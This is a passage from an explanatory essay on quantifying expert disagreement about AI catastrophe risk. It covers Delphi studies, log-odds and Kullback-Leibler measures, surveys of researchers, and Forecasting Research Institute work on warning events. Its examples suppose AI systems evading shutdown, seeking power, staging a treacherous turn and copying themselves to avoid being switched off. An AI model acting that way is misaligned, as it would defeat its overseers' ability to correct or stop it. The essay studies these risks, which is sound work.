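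Next, experts write down their reasons, which helps the assessor catch misunderstandings. One of the 24 risks in the Delphi study was harm to AI systems themselves, if they turn out to be capable of suffering. The comments showed that some experts were judging who is responsible for harm to AI systems, while others were judging who is responsible for harm to humans. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings to mean it is unimportant. Without the comments, they could easily have reported that experts had considered the risk and dismissed it.

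The third step is discussion, because experts may know different things. Discussion works badly if a senior person speaks first and everyone else defers, so in a Delphi study the experts exchange written arguments anonymously. One participant objected that the others were ignoring how often users deliberately provoke AI systems into producing toxic content. Anonymity lets a junior researcher make that point without contradicting a famous professor in person.

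The experts then revise their estimates in private, so they can change their minds without admitting it to colleagues or keep their views without seeming stubborn. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the research on Delphi studies in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than an average of separate individuals in twelve studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. This is decent evidence that the whole procedure helps, but it doesn't show which step is responsible. Many of the experiments also used students and questions with known answers, and the same test can't be run on forecasts of human extinction.

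Anonymity also has drawbacks. Experts may answer carelessly if nobody can hold them to their answers, and outsiders cannot check whether the right people were included. Anonymity is also hard to guarantee in a small field, where a job title and a distinctive opinion may be enough to identify someone. A reasonable compromise is to publish the list of participants but not who said what. Saeri and colleagues came close to this by naming many of the participants as authors while keeping their answers anonymous. The assessor still needs a private code for each person to match their first and second answers.

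Two experts are enough for a small version of the protocol. An assessor could privately ask Bostrom and Goertzel for their six conditional credences each, with a sentence or two of reasons for each credence, instead of choosing the values for them as Baum and colleagues did. Each man would then read the other's reasons, ask about anything unclear, and answer again in private. The assessor should keep both sets of answers, because the first will be closer to the two men's independent impressions and the second to their all-things-considered credences.

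## Measuring the disagreement and tracing it to particular statements

Once two experts have assigned credences to the same statements, the assessor can calculate how far apart they are overall and how much each statement contributes to the gap. The obvious measure is the difference in percentage points, but the choice of measure can change which experts seem to disagree most.

### Percentage points, ratios and log-odds

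In the 2017 model, using the values that Baum and colleagues chose for each man, Bostrom's credence in a catastrophe caused by superintelligence is 0.51 and Goertzel's is 0.10. These credences differ by 41 percentage points, or by a factor of about 5. They can also be compared by their log-odds, the natural logarithms of the odds. Bostrom's odds are about 1.05 to 1 and Goertzel's are 0.11 to 1, so their log-odds are 0.05 and −2.20, a difference of about 2.2.

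The next table compares this pair with two invented pairs and with the concerned and sceptical groups from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

| Pair | Percentage points | Ratio | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom 51%, Goertzel 10% | 41 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 0.9 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 21% and 20% | 1 | 1.05 | 0.06 |
| Concerned group 20%, sceptical group 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 | 5.3 |

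In percentage points, Bostrom and Goertzel disagree most, and the people at 1% and 0.1% are closer together than the people at 21% and 20%. By ratio or log-odds, the concerned and sceptical groups are much further apart than any other pair, and the people at 1% and 0.1% disagree slightly more than Bostrom and Goertzel do.

Percentage points are the right measure for someone deciding how much to spend on prevention. If a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, Bostrom expects 41 units more harm than Goertzel does, while the person at 1% expects only 0.9 units more than the person at 0.1%. Log-odds are better for measuring how much evidence would bring two people's estimates together, because evidence multiplies a person's odds. Evidence that is ten times more likely to be seen when a catastrophe is coming than when it isn't would move someone from 0.1% to 1%, and would move Goertzel from 10%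 to 53%.

Ratios are easy to understand for small risks, but they depend on which outcome you count. Bostrom's probability of a catastrophe is 5 times Goertzel's, but Goertzel's probability of avoiding one is only 1.8 times Bostrom's. The difference in log-odds is 2.2 for either outcome.

The choice of measure also affects how published results look. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that its panel's experts expect roughly five times as much risk of an AI catastrophe if progress is rapid as if it is slow. That is true of their medians for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 medians are 1% and 0.08%, a factor of more than twelve. The difference in percentage points is less than one for 2030 and eight for 2100, when the medians are 10% and 2%. Someone could therefore use the same forecasts to argue that the speed of progress matters most for the near future, by citing the ratio, or for the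 distant future, by citing the difference. An assessor should publish both credences along with any measure of the gap.

### Kullback-Leibler divergence

Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much more surprised you expect another person to be than yourself when you both learn the outcome. A person's surprise at an outcome is the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability they gave it, so it is zero for an outcome they were certain of and very large for one they thought almost impossible.

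If the catastrophe happened, Goertzel's surprise would be ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 and Bostrom's would be ln(1/0.513) = 0.67, which is 1.64 less. If it did not happen, Goertzel would be less surprised than Bostrom, by 0.61. Bostrom thinks the first outcome has a probability of 0.513 and the second 0.487, so he expects Goertzel's extra surprise to average 0.513 × 1.64 − 0.487 × 0.61 = 0.54. In general, for a person with credence p looking at someone with credence q,

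D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence depends on whose credence comes first, because each person averages over the outcomes using their own probabilities. Using Goertzel's probabilities, it is 0.39. The asymmetry is larger for the two groups in the table, with a divergence of 0.85 using the concerned group's probabilities and 0.22 using the sceptics'. The concerned group sees a one-in-five chance of an event that would astonish the sceptics. The sceptics expect the event not to happen, and that outcome would only mildly surprise the concerned group.

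For the people at 1% and 0.1%, the divergence is only 0.014 from the side of the person at 1%, although their log-odds differ as much as Bostrom's and Goertzel's. The event would probably not happen, which would surprise neither of them. The divergence therefore depends on how much the outcome is likely to favour one forecaster over the other, as well as on how far apart their numbers are. An assessor who wants a single number that treats both people alike can add the divergences from both sides. The sum equals the difference in credences multiplied by the difference in log-odds, which for Bostrom and Goertzel is 0.413 × 2.25 = 0.93.

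### Dividing the gap among the statements

None of these measures shows why two people disagree, but logarithms can when the risk is a product. Bostrom and Goertzel have different values for three statements in the model. Dividing Bostrom's value by Goertzel's for each statement gives three ratios, which multiply to 5.13, the ratio between their totals. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the logarithm of each ratio can be read as that statement's share of the disagreement.

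| Statement | Bostrom | Goertzel | Ratio | Logarithm | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.182 | 11% |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 | 0.811 | 50% |
| The AI does not give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.642 | 39% |
| All three | 0.513 | 0.1 | 5.13 | 1.635 | 100% |

With these values, nearly 90% of the disagreement is about whether the AI ends up with safe goals. The dispute over the treacherous turn mainly affects the first statement. If Goertzel accepted Bostrom's 0.6 for containment, his total would rise only from 0.10 to 0.12, and Bostrom's would still be more than four times as high.

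It would be simpler to start with Goertzel's values, replace them with Bostrom's one at a time, and note how much the total rises, but the result depends on the order. Containment accounts for 2 of the 41 percentage points if the assessor replaces it first and 8.6 if last. Averaging over all six orders gives shares of 12%, 49% and 39%. The logarithms give very similar shares with much less work.

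The shares are only as reliable as the values used to calculate them. If Baum and colleagues had given Goertzel 0.2 for containment instead of 0.5, containment's share would have been 43%, making it the largest source of disagreement. Before telling two experts what they disagree about, an assessor should check how much each value could change without altering the ranking.

The method fails if anyone gives a statement a probability of zero, which has no logarithm. It also fails when a catastrophe can happen in several ways, because the probabilities then add instead of multiplying. Suppose one expert gives 10% to an AI takeover and 2% to a war started by AI, another gives 1% and 2%, and at most one of these can happen. Their totals are 12% and 3%. Here the assessor should subtract one expert's figures from the other's, which shows that the whole nine-point gap comes from the takeover. The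 assessor can then use logarithms to divide the gap between their takeover estimates among the steps that lead to a takeover.

Percentage shares are also misleading when disagreements cancel out, as they did between David Wallace and the software engineer, who both put the risk in Carlsmith's argument at 2%. Wallace skipped the last premise, but multiplying the first five gives 1.7% for him and 3.2% for the engineer. The engineer's probability for the first premise, that powerful planning systems become possible, was nine times Wallace's. Wallace's probability for the fourth, that some of these systems do serious damage, was 9.5 times the engineer's. These ratios are much more informative than the two premises' shares of the small remaining gap, which come to about 340% and −350%.

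### Uncertainty within people and disagreement between them

Forecasts of a quantity, such as how much people will use AI, vary because experts expect different amounts and because each expert is unsure. Suppose Maya thinks AI will assist with either 10% or 30% of working hours, Tom thinks either 30% or 50%, and each considers their two possibilities equally likely. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 100 for each of them. Their four possibilities together have a mean of 30 and a variance of 200. That total is the average of their own variances, 100, plus the variance between Maya's mean of 20 and Tom's mean of 40, which is also 100. Statisticians call this the law of total variance, and it holds for any number of people.

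*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* applies the law of total variance to the LEAP experts' forecasts. Each expert gave the values that they thought the outcome had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The researchers fitted a curve to each expert's three answers, averaged the curves, and split the variance of the result. Across all questions of this type, experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and differences between experts accounted for 51%.

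For the share of US working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the split was 53% and 47%. The middle half of the experts gave central forecasts between 9% and 30%. The median expert's own low and high forecasts were 9% and 28%, so a typical expert's uncertainty was about as wide as the spread among experts. Disagreement grew faster than individual uncertainty for later dates. For 2025, individual uncertainty had made up 65% of the variation.

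These percentages depend on the curves. Nobody gave forecasts beyond the middle half of their own range, so the researchers had to assume a shape for the rest, and variance is sensitive to extreme outcomes.

The half-and-half result also doesn't apply to p(doom). A single credence p in a yes-or-no event has a variance of p(1 − p), even for an expert who is sure that p is the right number. This is 0.25 for Bostrom and 0.09 for Goertzel, an average of 0.17, while the variance between their credences is 0.043. By this calculation only 20% of the total variance is disagreement, although one credence is five times the other. For the concerned and sceptical groups, the share is 11%.

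### The pace of progress or its effects

A forecast about AI usually combines a view of how fast AI will improve with a view of what will happen if it does. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated the two views in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to give the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and to make economic forecasts for each scenario.

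Suppose Maya shares the LEAP medians for 2050 (5% if progress is rapid, 1% if it is slow) and gives rapid progress a probability of 0.3, for an overall credence of 2.2%. Tom gives rapid progress a probability of 0.6 and puts the risk at 20% if it is rapid and 1% if it is slow, for an overall credence of 12.4%. Adopting only Tom's probability of rapid progress would raise Maya's credence to 3.4%, while adopting only his risk estimates would raise it to 6.7%. The risk estimates are therefore the better place to look for the source of their disagreement, although neither change alone would close half of the gap.

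Karger and colleagues found a similar pattern for the economy. Experts disagreed about long-run effects mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do, and less because they expected it at different times. Economists' forecasts were fairly close together overall but spread out when they had to assume rapid progress. The economic researcher Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that disagreement about AI's economic effects is mostly about the pace of progress. Differences between the five groups were also small compared with differences within them, so an expert's profession is a poor guide to their forecast.

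The same may not hold for catastrophe, though the superforecasters who rated Carlsmith's premises disagreed with him more about the effects of powerful AI than about its arrival.

### Two clusters of opinion among 111 researchers

Field looked for the beliefs behind experts' concern or lack of it. He used the language model Claude to extract AI researchers' objections to worrying about AI from transcripts of 42 interviews, and turned the nine main ones into statements. His 111 respondents rated their agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

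| Statement (shortened) | Share agreeing | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 |
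| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 |

Safety researchers and academics gave similar answers on whether advanced AIs will try to preserve themselves, but very different answers on whether people could still turn them off. The sample included few safety researchers, so their averages are rough. Some experts also agreed with two compatible statements that look like opposites. Since 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstate those risks, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

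Field found that people who saw future AIs as tools were more likely to think that the risks are overstated, that an off switch will always work, and that the world should build AGI soon. He calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. People with the opposing "AI as uncontrollable agent" view expect self-preservation drives to emerge and think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Respondents who thought the world should never build AGI averaged 1.8 on the off-switch statement, compared with 3.4 among those who wanted it soon.

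These clusters of beliefs don't show that the researchers fall into two camps, because the same correlations would appear if people were spread evenly between the two views. Many of the links may also be weak. Field counted any statistically significant correlation above 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 explains only about 6% of the variation in an answer. Still, when two experts disagree about several of these statements, their disagreements may not all be separate disputes.

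### Ignorance or selection

Field's link between familiarity with AI safety and worry about AI appears in the answers to particular statements. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated negatively (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate the risks. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

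The safety researchers alone could have produced most of that correlation. They made up about 9% of the sample, mostly came from a single fellowship programme, and agreed less than everyone else that the risks are overstated, by about 1.7 points. If they also averaged two points higher on the five-point familiarity scale, and familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3, the correlation across the whole sample would be about −0.19 even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the other respondents. These researchers were probably worried about the risks before they knew the vocabulary, which they learn on the job.

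If ignorance were the main cause, teaching people should make them more worried. Field tested this by randomly assigning respondents one of four short passages. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the ignorance explanation, because the reading took under five minutes and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per passage. But Field interprets the small changes as a sign that people hold settled worldviews, which fits poorly with the idea that sceptics haven't heard the arguments. The less informed members of the Harvard audience did become more worried, but that event had no comparison group.

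The familiarity questions also tested whether respondents knew the terms, and someone can know an idea without knowing its term. Only 21% of respondents knew "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well, but 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much the same idea.

Selection therefore explains the link at least as well as ignorance does, and both may contribute. A first check would be to calculate the correlation among academics alone. If it disappeared, that would mean the correlation came from including the safety researchers. If it remained, academics might still have read more because they were already worried. Only a longer randomised course could show whether learning the arguments changes people's minds.

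### Sorting arguments by the kind of premise

Surveys like Field's can only find disagreements about statements the researcher thought to include. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) instead uses what people had already said in 463 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives.

Two language models independently broke the guests' arguments about AI into premises, including unstated ones an argument needed to make sense, and a third model combined their results. The models labelled each premise as a present or past fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. They then paired each of 26 optimistic arguments about existential risk with each of 43 pessimistic ones, and judged that 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs contained a real disagreement. For each of these, they looked for the root, the earliest conflict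 between the two arguments that did not depend on another conflict.

Truong and colleagues revised the study in September 2026, using many more pairs.

| Kind of premise at the root | First version (1,118 pairs compared) | Revised version (9,182 pairs compared) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 37% | 40% |
| Forecast | 27% | 26% |
| Fact | 19% | 19% |
| Definition | 17% | about 4% |
| Value judgement | 1% | 11% |

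In both versions, about two-thirds of the disagreements began with a causal claim or a forecast. Many of the causal disputes were about whether people can design advanced AI to be safe or whether it will develop properties that no designer could foresee. In the first version, value judgements made up 15% of the premises in these arguments but were the root of only 1% of the disagreements. This is not very surprising, since hardly anyone thinks extinction would be good. Values matter more in deciding how much risk is worth taking, and people who agree on the probability of extinction can still disagree about that.

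The shares for definitions and values changed a lot between the versions, so it would be unwise to rely on either. The larger set of arguments or changes in the procedure could explain this. The share for causal claims and forecasts was much more stable, but the models may be biased towards finding causal disagreements. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which language models identified the sources of conflicts nearly as well as people did but blamed too many of them on differences in causal beliefs.

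The categories are also hard to apply. In one of the study's examples, Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic about AI risk, holds that people can control AI's behaviour through design, while Roman Yampolskiy holds that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. The models classified this disagreement as factual, but no superintelligence exists yet, and the disagreement could just as well be about a forecast or a causal claim.

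In the revised version, both of the models doing the initial coding found the conflict that ended up in the final analysis 74% of the time. When they did, they agreed on its type 85% of the time, so they agreed on both the conflict and its type in about 63% of cases (0.74 × 0.85). Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. They checked whether the models had reported the arguments faithfully, but not whether the models had found the right root.

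The number of pairs also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The first version's 1,118 pairs came from only 69 arguments, and each pessimistic argument appeared in 26 pairs. If the models misread one of those arguments, the mistake could affect all 26.

Even perfect coding would show only how often each kind of premise starts a disagreement, not how much it changes anyone's credence. Containment and safe goals would each count as one conflict between Bostrom and Goertzel, although containment accounts for 11% of the gap when measured in logarithms. Automatic coding is more useful earlier, for finding statements that experts dispute in public. The assessor can then ask those experts for their credences and measure how much each statement contributes to their disagreement.

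## Finding the future events that would bring experts closer together

Most of the disputes that Truong and colleagues traced began with a forecast or a claim about causes, and future events may settle some of them. The assessor therefore looks for events that could happen in the next few decades and would change what experts believe about a later catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find such events by interviewing experts one at a time and by paying sceptical and worried people to argue with each other for eight weeks.

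### From an interview to a finished question

A conditional tree is a diagram that starts from a person's credence in a catastrophe and branches wherever an earlier event might or might not happen. Each branch ends in the credence the person would have if the events along it turned out that way. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) built the trees in *Conditional Trees* from one-hour interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and related risks.

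The interviewer took about ten minutes to explain the method and promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the project's most valuable questions. The expert then estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as the world's population falling below 5,000.

The expert spent most of the hour on warning signs, which are events that would make extinction look more likely. The expert listed possible events, usually for three successive dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, then chose the best ones and made them more specific. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, assuming, if necessary, that the earlier ones had happened. The expert then gave a new probability of extinction for each event, assuming that event happened.

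The experts' descriptions were often too vague to forecast, so a separate team turned them into questions. One expert had imagined AI shutting many people out of some important part of public life, followed by a weak response. The team listed five kinds of events, any of which would count if it happened by 2030. For example, AI systems might freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for a year, or stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a democracy from taking part in a national election. The team checked for harmless events that would count and serious ones that wouldn't, and adjusted thresholds that made the answer too predictable. The expert could then comment on the result.

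Some of the original idea can still get lost. The finished question left out the feeble response, and one of the five ways was for AI systems to keep over 10% of a population off parts of the internet for three months. An automated age check that kept children off social media might count, though it would be poor evidence that AI will kill everyone.

### How much one person expects to learn

An event is informative for someone if it has a reasonable chance of happening and would change their mind. The value of information combines the two. If U is the catastrophe and c is the event,

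VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c)‖P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c)‖P(U)),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, used here to measure how far a person's new credence is from their old one.

Suppose Nadia's credence in a catastrophe is 0.10. She thinks there is a 0.2 chance that by 2030 an AI will evade its developers' attempts to switch it off, and her credence would rise to 0.3 if that happened. If it doesn't happen, her credence must be (0.10 − 0.2 × 0.3)/0.8 = 0.05. The divergence is 0.154 for the move from 0.10 to 0.3 and 0.017 for the move from 0.10 to 0.05. The value of information is therefore 0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.017 = 0.044.

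That number means little by itself, and it can't be compared with a sceptic's, because someone with a credence of 0.001 is already almost certain and has little left to learn. The institute therefore divides the value by its maximum, which is what the person would expect to learn from an infallible oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe will happen. Nadia expects the oracle to say yes with probability 0.1 and no with probability 0.9, so her maximum is 0.1 × ln(1/0.1) + 0.9 × ln(1/0.9) = 0.325. Her event scores 0.044/0.325, or about 14%. The sceptic's maximum is only 0.008, about a fortieth of hers.

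The scores depend on people giving consistent answers. For example, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% cannot also give an event a 50% chance and say that extinction would be 5% likely if it happened, because those two answers imply at least a 2.5% chance of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues found that even their forecasters often made this mistake at first, and their survey prompted people to revise such answers.

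### How much two people's disagreement should shrink

An event can be informative for two people without bringing them closer. The value of discrimination compares how far apart they are now with how far apart they should expect to be once they know whether the event happened. Suppose Oskar's credence in the catastrophe is 0.01. He gives the event a probability of 0.05 and would raise his credence to 0.10 if it happened, so he would lower it to about 0.005 if it didn't.

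| | Nadia | Oskar | Gap in percentage points | Difference in log-odds | Sum of divergences from both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 1% | 9 | 2.40 | 0.216 |
| The event happens | 30% | 10% | 20 | 1.35 | 0.270 |
| The event does not happen | 5% | 0.5% | 4.5 | 2.30 | 0.103 |

The last column shows the institute's measure of disagreement. To average its two possible future values, the assessor needs a single probability for the event, but Nadia gives 0.2 and Oskar gives 0.05. The institute takes the geometric mean of their odds, √(0.25 × 0.053) ≈ 0.115, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.10. The expected disagreement is then 0.10 × 0.270 + 0.90 × 0.103, or about 0.120, which is 44% less than the present 0.216.

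All of this improvement comes from the case in which the AI does not evade its developers. If it did, the gap would more than double in percentage points and the sum of divergences would rise by a quarter. Only the log-odds would move closer together. Oskar could therefore multiply his estimate by ten after a frightening event, and the two of them would still disagree more than before on the other two measures.

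The ideal event is one whose likelihood two people disagree about but which they would interpret in the same way. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives the example of Alice, who puts the risk at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob 44%. Learning whether the growth happened should remove over 99% of their disagreement. By contrast, two people who agree on how likely an event is cannot expect it to narrow the gap between them in percentage points. Each person's possible future credences must average to their present one, so the gap between the two people must on average be at least as large as it is today.

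The model of Bostrom and Goertzel contains one statement of each kind. If people managed to give the AI safe goals, both men's overall credences would fall to 0. If people failed, Bostrom's would rise to 0.57 and Goertzel's to 0.25. Their credences in failure are far apart, at 0.9 and 0.4, so learning which happens should remove about 66% of their disagreement. Their credences that containment fails are close, at 0.6 and 0.5, but if it did fail, their overall credences would be 0.86 and 0.20. Learning whether containment fails should therefore increase their disagreement by about 23%.

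But if Bostrom is right about the treacherous turn, nobody would learn about the AI's goals in time, so the assessor needs an earlier sign, such as the "sordid stumble" that Goertzel expects.

### What the interviews produced

The 24 interviews led to 75 questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each, which helped the team choose a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent around twenty minutes on each shortlisted question. For comparison, they also judged ten popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts who were worried about AI each answered a random selection of the shortlisted questions, so each question got only four to six answers from this group.

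Among questions with answers due by about 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later dates, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance. The next table gives some of the scores as percentages of the maximum value of information.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
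|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people, against human intentions, and the world's response barely reduces the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning at least doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers try to shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
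| Experts think that creating an extinction-level virus is feasible and may become cheap | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Spending on AI is very high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| There is still no AI that is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| Popular question: OpenAI announces that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | 2027 | 0.3% | not asked |
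| Popular question: a machine outscores graduate students in a two-hour test | 2040 | 0.1% | 4.2% |

The second row shows how much one answer can change these averages. One superforecaster gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised their credence in extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of that person's total extinction risk therefore came from scenarios in which the event happens (0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005), which gave the question a score of 25%. Without that answer, the average would drop from 3.6% to about 0.5%, and the advantage of the interview questions for 2030 would shrink by roughly a third. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

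The comparison was also easy to win, because people who write questions for forecasting websites mostly choose subjects that are interesting in themselves. One such question, whether a language model will beat a chess grandmaster, scored zero here. It is still useful to know that a deliberate search for warning signs does better, but this doesn't show that expert interviews are needed. Asking the websites' users for informative questions might work nearly as well and cost much less.

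Picking the best questions in advance was difficult too. The team had asked colleagues who knew the worried experts well to predict which questions those experts would find informative. For the 2030 questions, these predictions were misleading. A question about AI buying goods without human help, which the team had drawn at random from the bottom half of the list, ranked second with the experts.

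The two groups disagreed most about what it would mean if there were no aligned AI by 2070. This was the experts' best question, but a lack of aligned AI would have made the superforecasters slightly less worried on average. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took it as a sign that no capable AI had been built, while the experts probably pictured one that nobody could trust. The question covers both situations, so splitting it in two would clearly improve it.

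### Eight weeks of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The institute ran one in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024. A version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The other eleven were concerned about AI risk. They were AI safety researchers and other specialists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%.

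The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that left humanity with a tiny population or destitute for a million years. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants debated in writing on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. In the calls, they had to summarise each other's views and suggest events that might change their minds.

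| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds, and the discussions may have caused little of that change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously. GPT-4 had come out just before the project started. The project had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news without joining the debate, so the effect of the discussions can't be separated from the effect of the news.

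Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: that the two sides had not understood each other, that they expected different things to happen before 2030, that they expected different things in the more distant future, and that they reasoned differently about the world in general.

When asked for the other side's best arguments, each group gave a list much like its opponents' own, so misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main problem. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone and that the case for expecting this was mostly theoretical. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants expected rapid progress and thought alignment was difficult.

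However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed one gap in the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list. It left out the concerned group's first point, that humanity's survival also requires many things to go right, which is the idea behind Soares's reversed chain. The sceptics missed this point even though it answers the first of their own arguments, that "many things must go wrong".

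At the Harvard event, by contrast, many people raised their estimates after an hour. But most of that audience had never had to defend an estimate, while the sceptics here had been through months of the same debate in the 2022 tournament, where the two sides had also barely moved. Discussion did little to change the views of these 22 people, but they had already heard most of the arguments, and the organisers had picked them for their strong disagreement. The result therefore does not show that discussion cannot change anyone's mind about AI risk.

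### What events before 2030 could settle

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants made forecasts on 33 of them, taking about ten minutes for each. They also spent about an hour on each of four more questions, which were either other cruxes or more carefully worded versions of the 33.

The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, 49 could expect this question to reduce their disagreement more than any other due by 2030.

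Even so, the reduction was small. In the pair with the median result, a sceptic with the alias Blake had a credence of 0.2% and a concerned participant called Yael had 22.9%. If METR found such abilities, Blake would move only to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%. If it didn't, they would move to 0.196% and 19.4%. The gap would widen to about 30 percentage points in the first case and narrow to about 19 in the second. The geometric mean of their odds that METR would find these abilities gives a probability of 22%, and at that probability the expected disagreement falls by 5.35%.

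Rosenberg and colleagues translate the 5.35% reduction into a fall in the gap between Blake and Yael from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points. But the 5.35% is a fall in divergence. Averaging the gaps themselves gives about 21.7, so the question should bring the two about one point closer, not 1.2.

As with Nadia and Oskar, most of the convergence would come from METR finding no such abilities, which would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to about 23%. If METR did find them, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic saw only a 1% chance of that finding. Some concerned participants would even become less worried if METR found them, because it would mean that people were testing AI properly and might act on the results.

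The question each group found most informative was about the opinions of people it trusted. The sceptics would learn most from whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster had raised their estimate of the risk of extinction to 5% or more. The concerned group would learn most from whether three of five named alignment researchers had halved their estimates. These answers are reasonable, since trusted colleagues would presumably have changed their minds because of important new evidence, but they don't tell an assessor what that evidence might be.

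The question about alignment researchers was also the one most likely to widen the gap between the groups. Riley, an alias for a concerned participant, forecast 30% and would drop to 15% if the researchers became less worried, or rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, forecast one in a billion and would not change her forecast either way. She also thought the researchers were very unlikely to become less worried, so the gap is more likely to widen than narrow under the institute's measure.

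Six questions had no value for the median member of either group. They included whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030, whether the government would require AI systems to be tested before release, and whether AI would become a partisan issue. People argue about these questions in public, but most participants thought the answers had no bearing on whether AI will destroy humanity.

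An event can also be alarming but so unlikely that experts expect to learn little from watching for it. The median sceptic would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, but gave that only about a 0.2% chance of happening. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags. A government that wants to know when to act should still keep a list of them.

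No single question was likely to close a large gap. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because otherwise their estimate should already be above 0.1%. Several events together might narrow the gap further, but the collaboration did not ask about combinations.

McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about every combination of four warning events: the million deaths, the mass exclusion from public life, the cheap virus and the power-seeking AI. In this survey, their average credence in extinction by 2100 was 0.94%. It would be about a third as high if none of the events happened. If all four happened, it would be about eleven times as high, or about 10%, which is below the worried experts' current average of 17%.

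### Disagreement over a longer period

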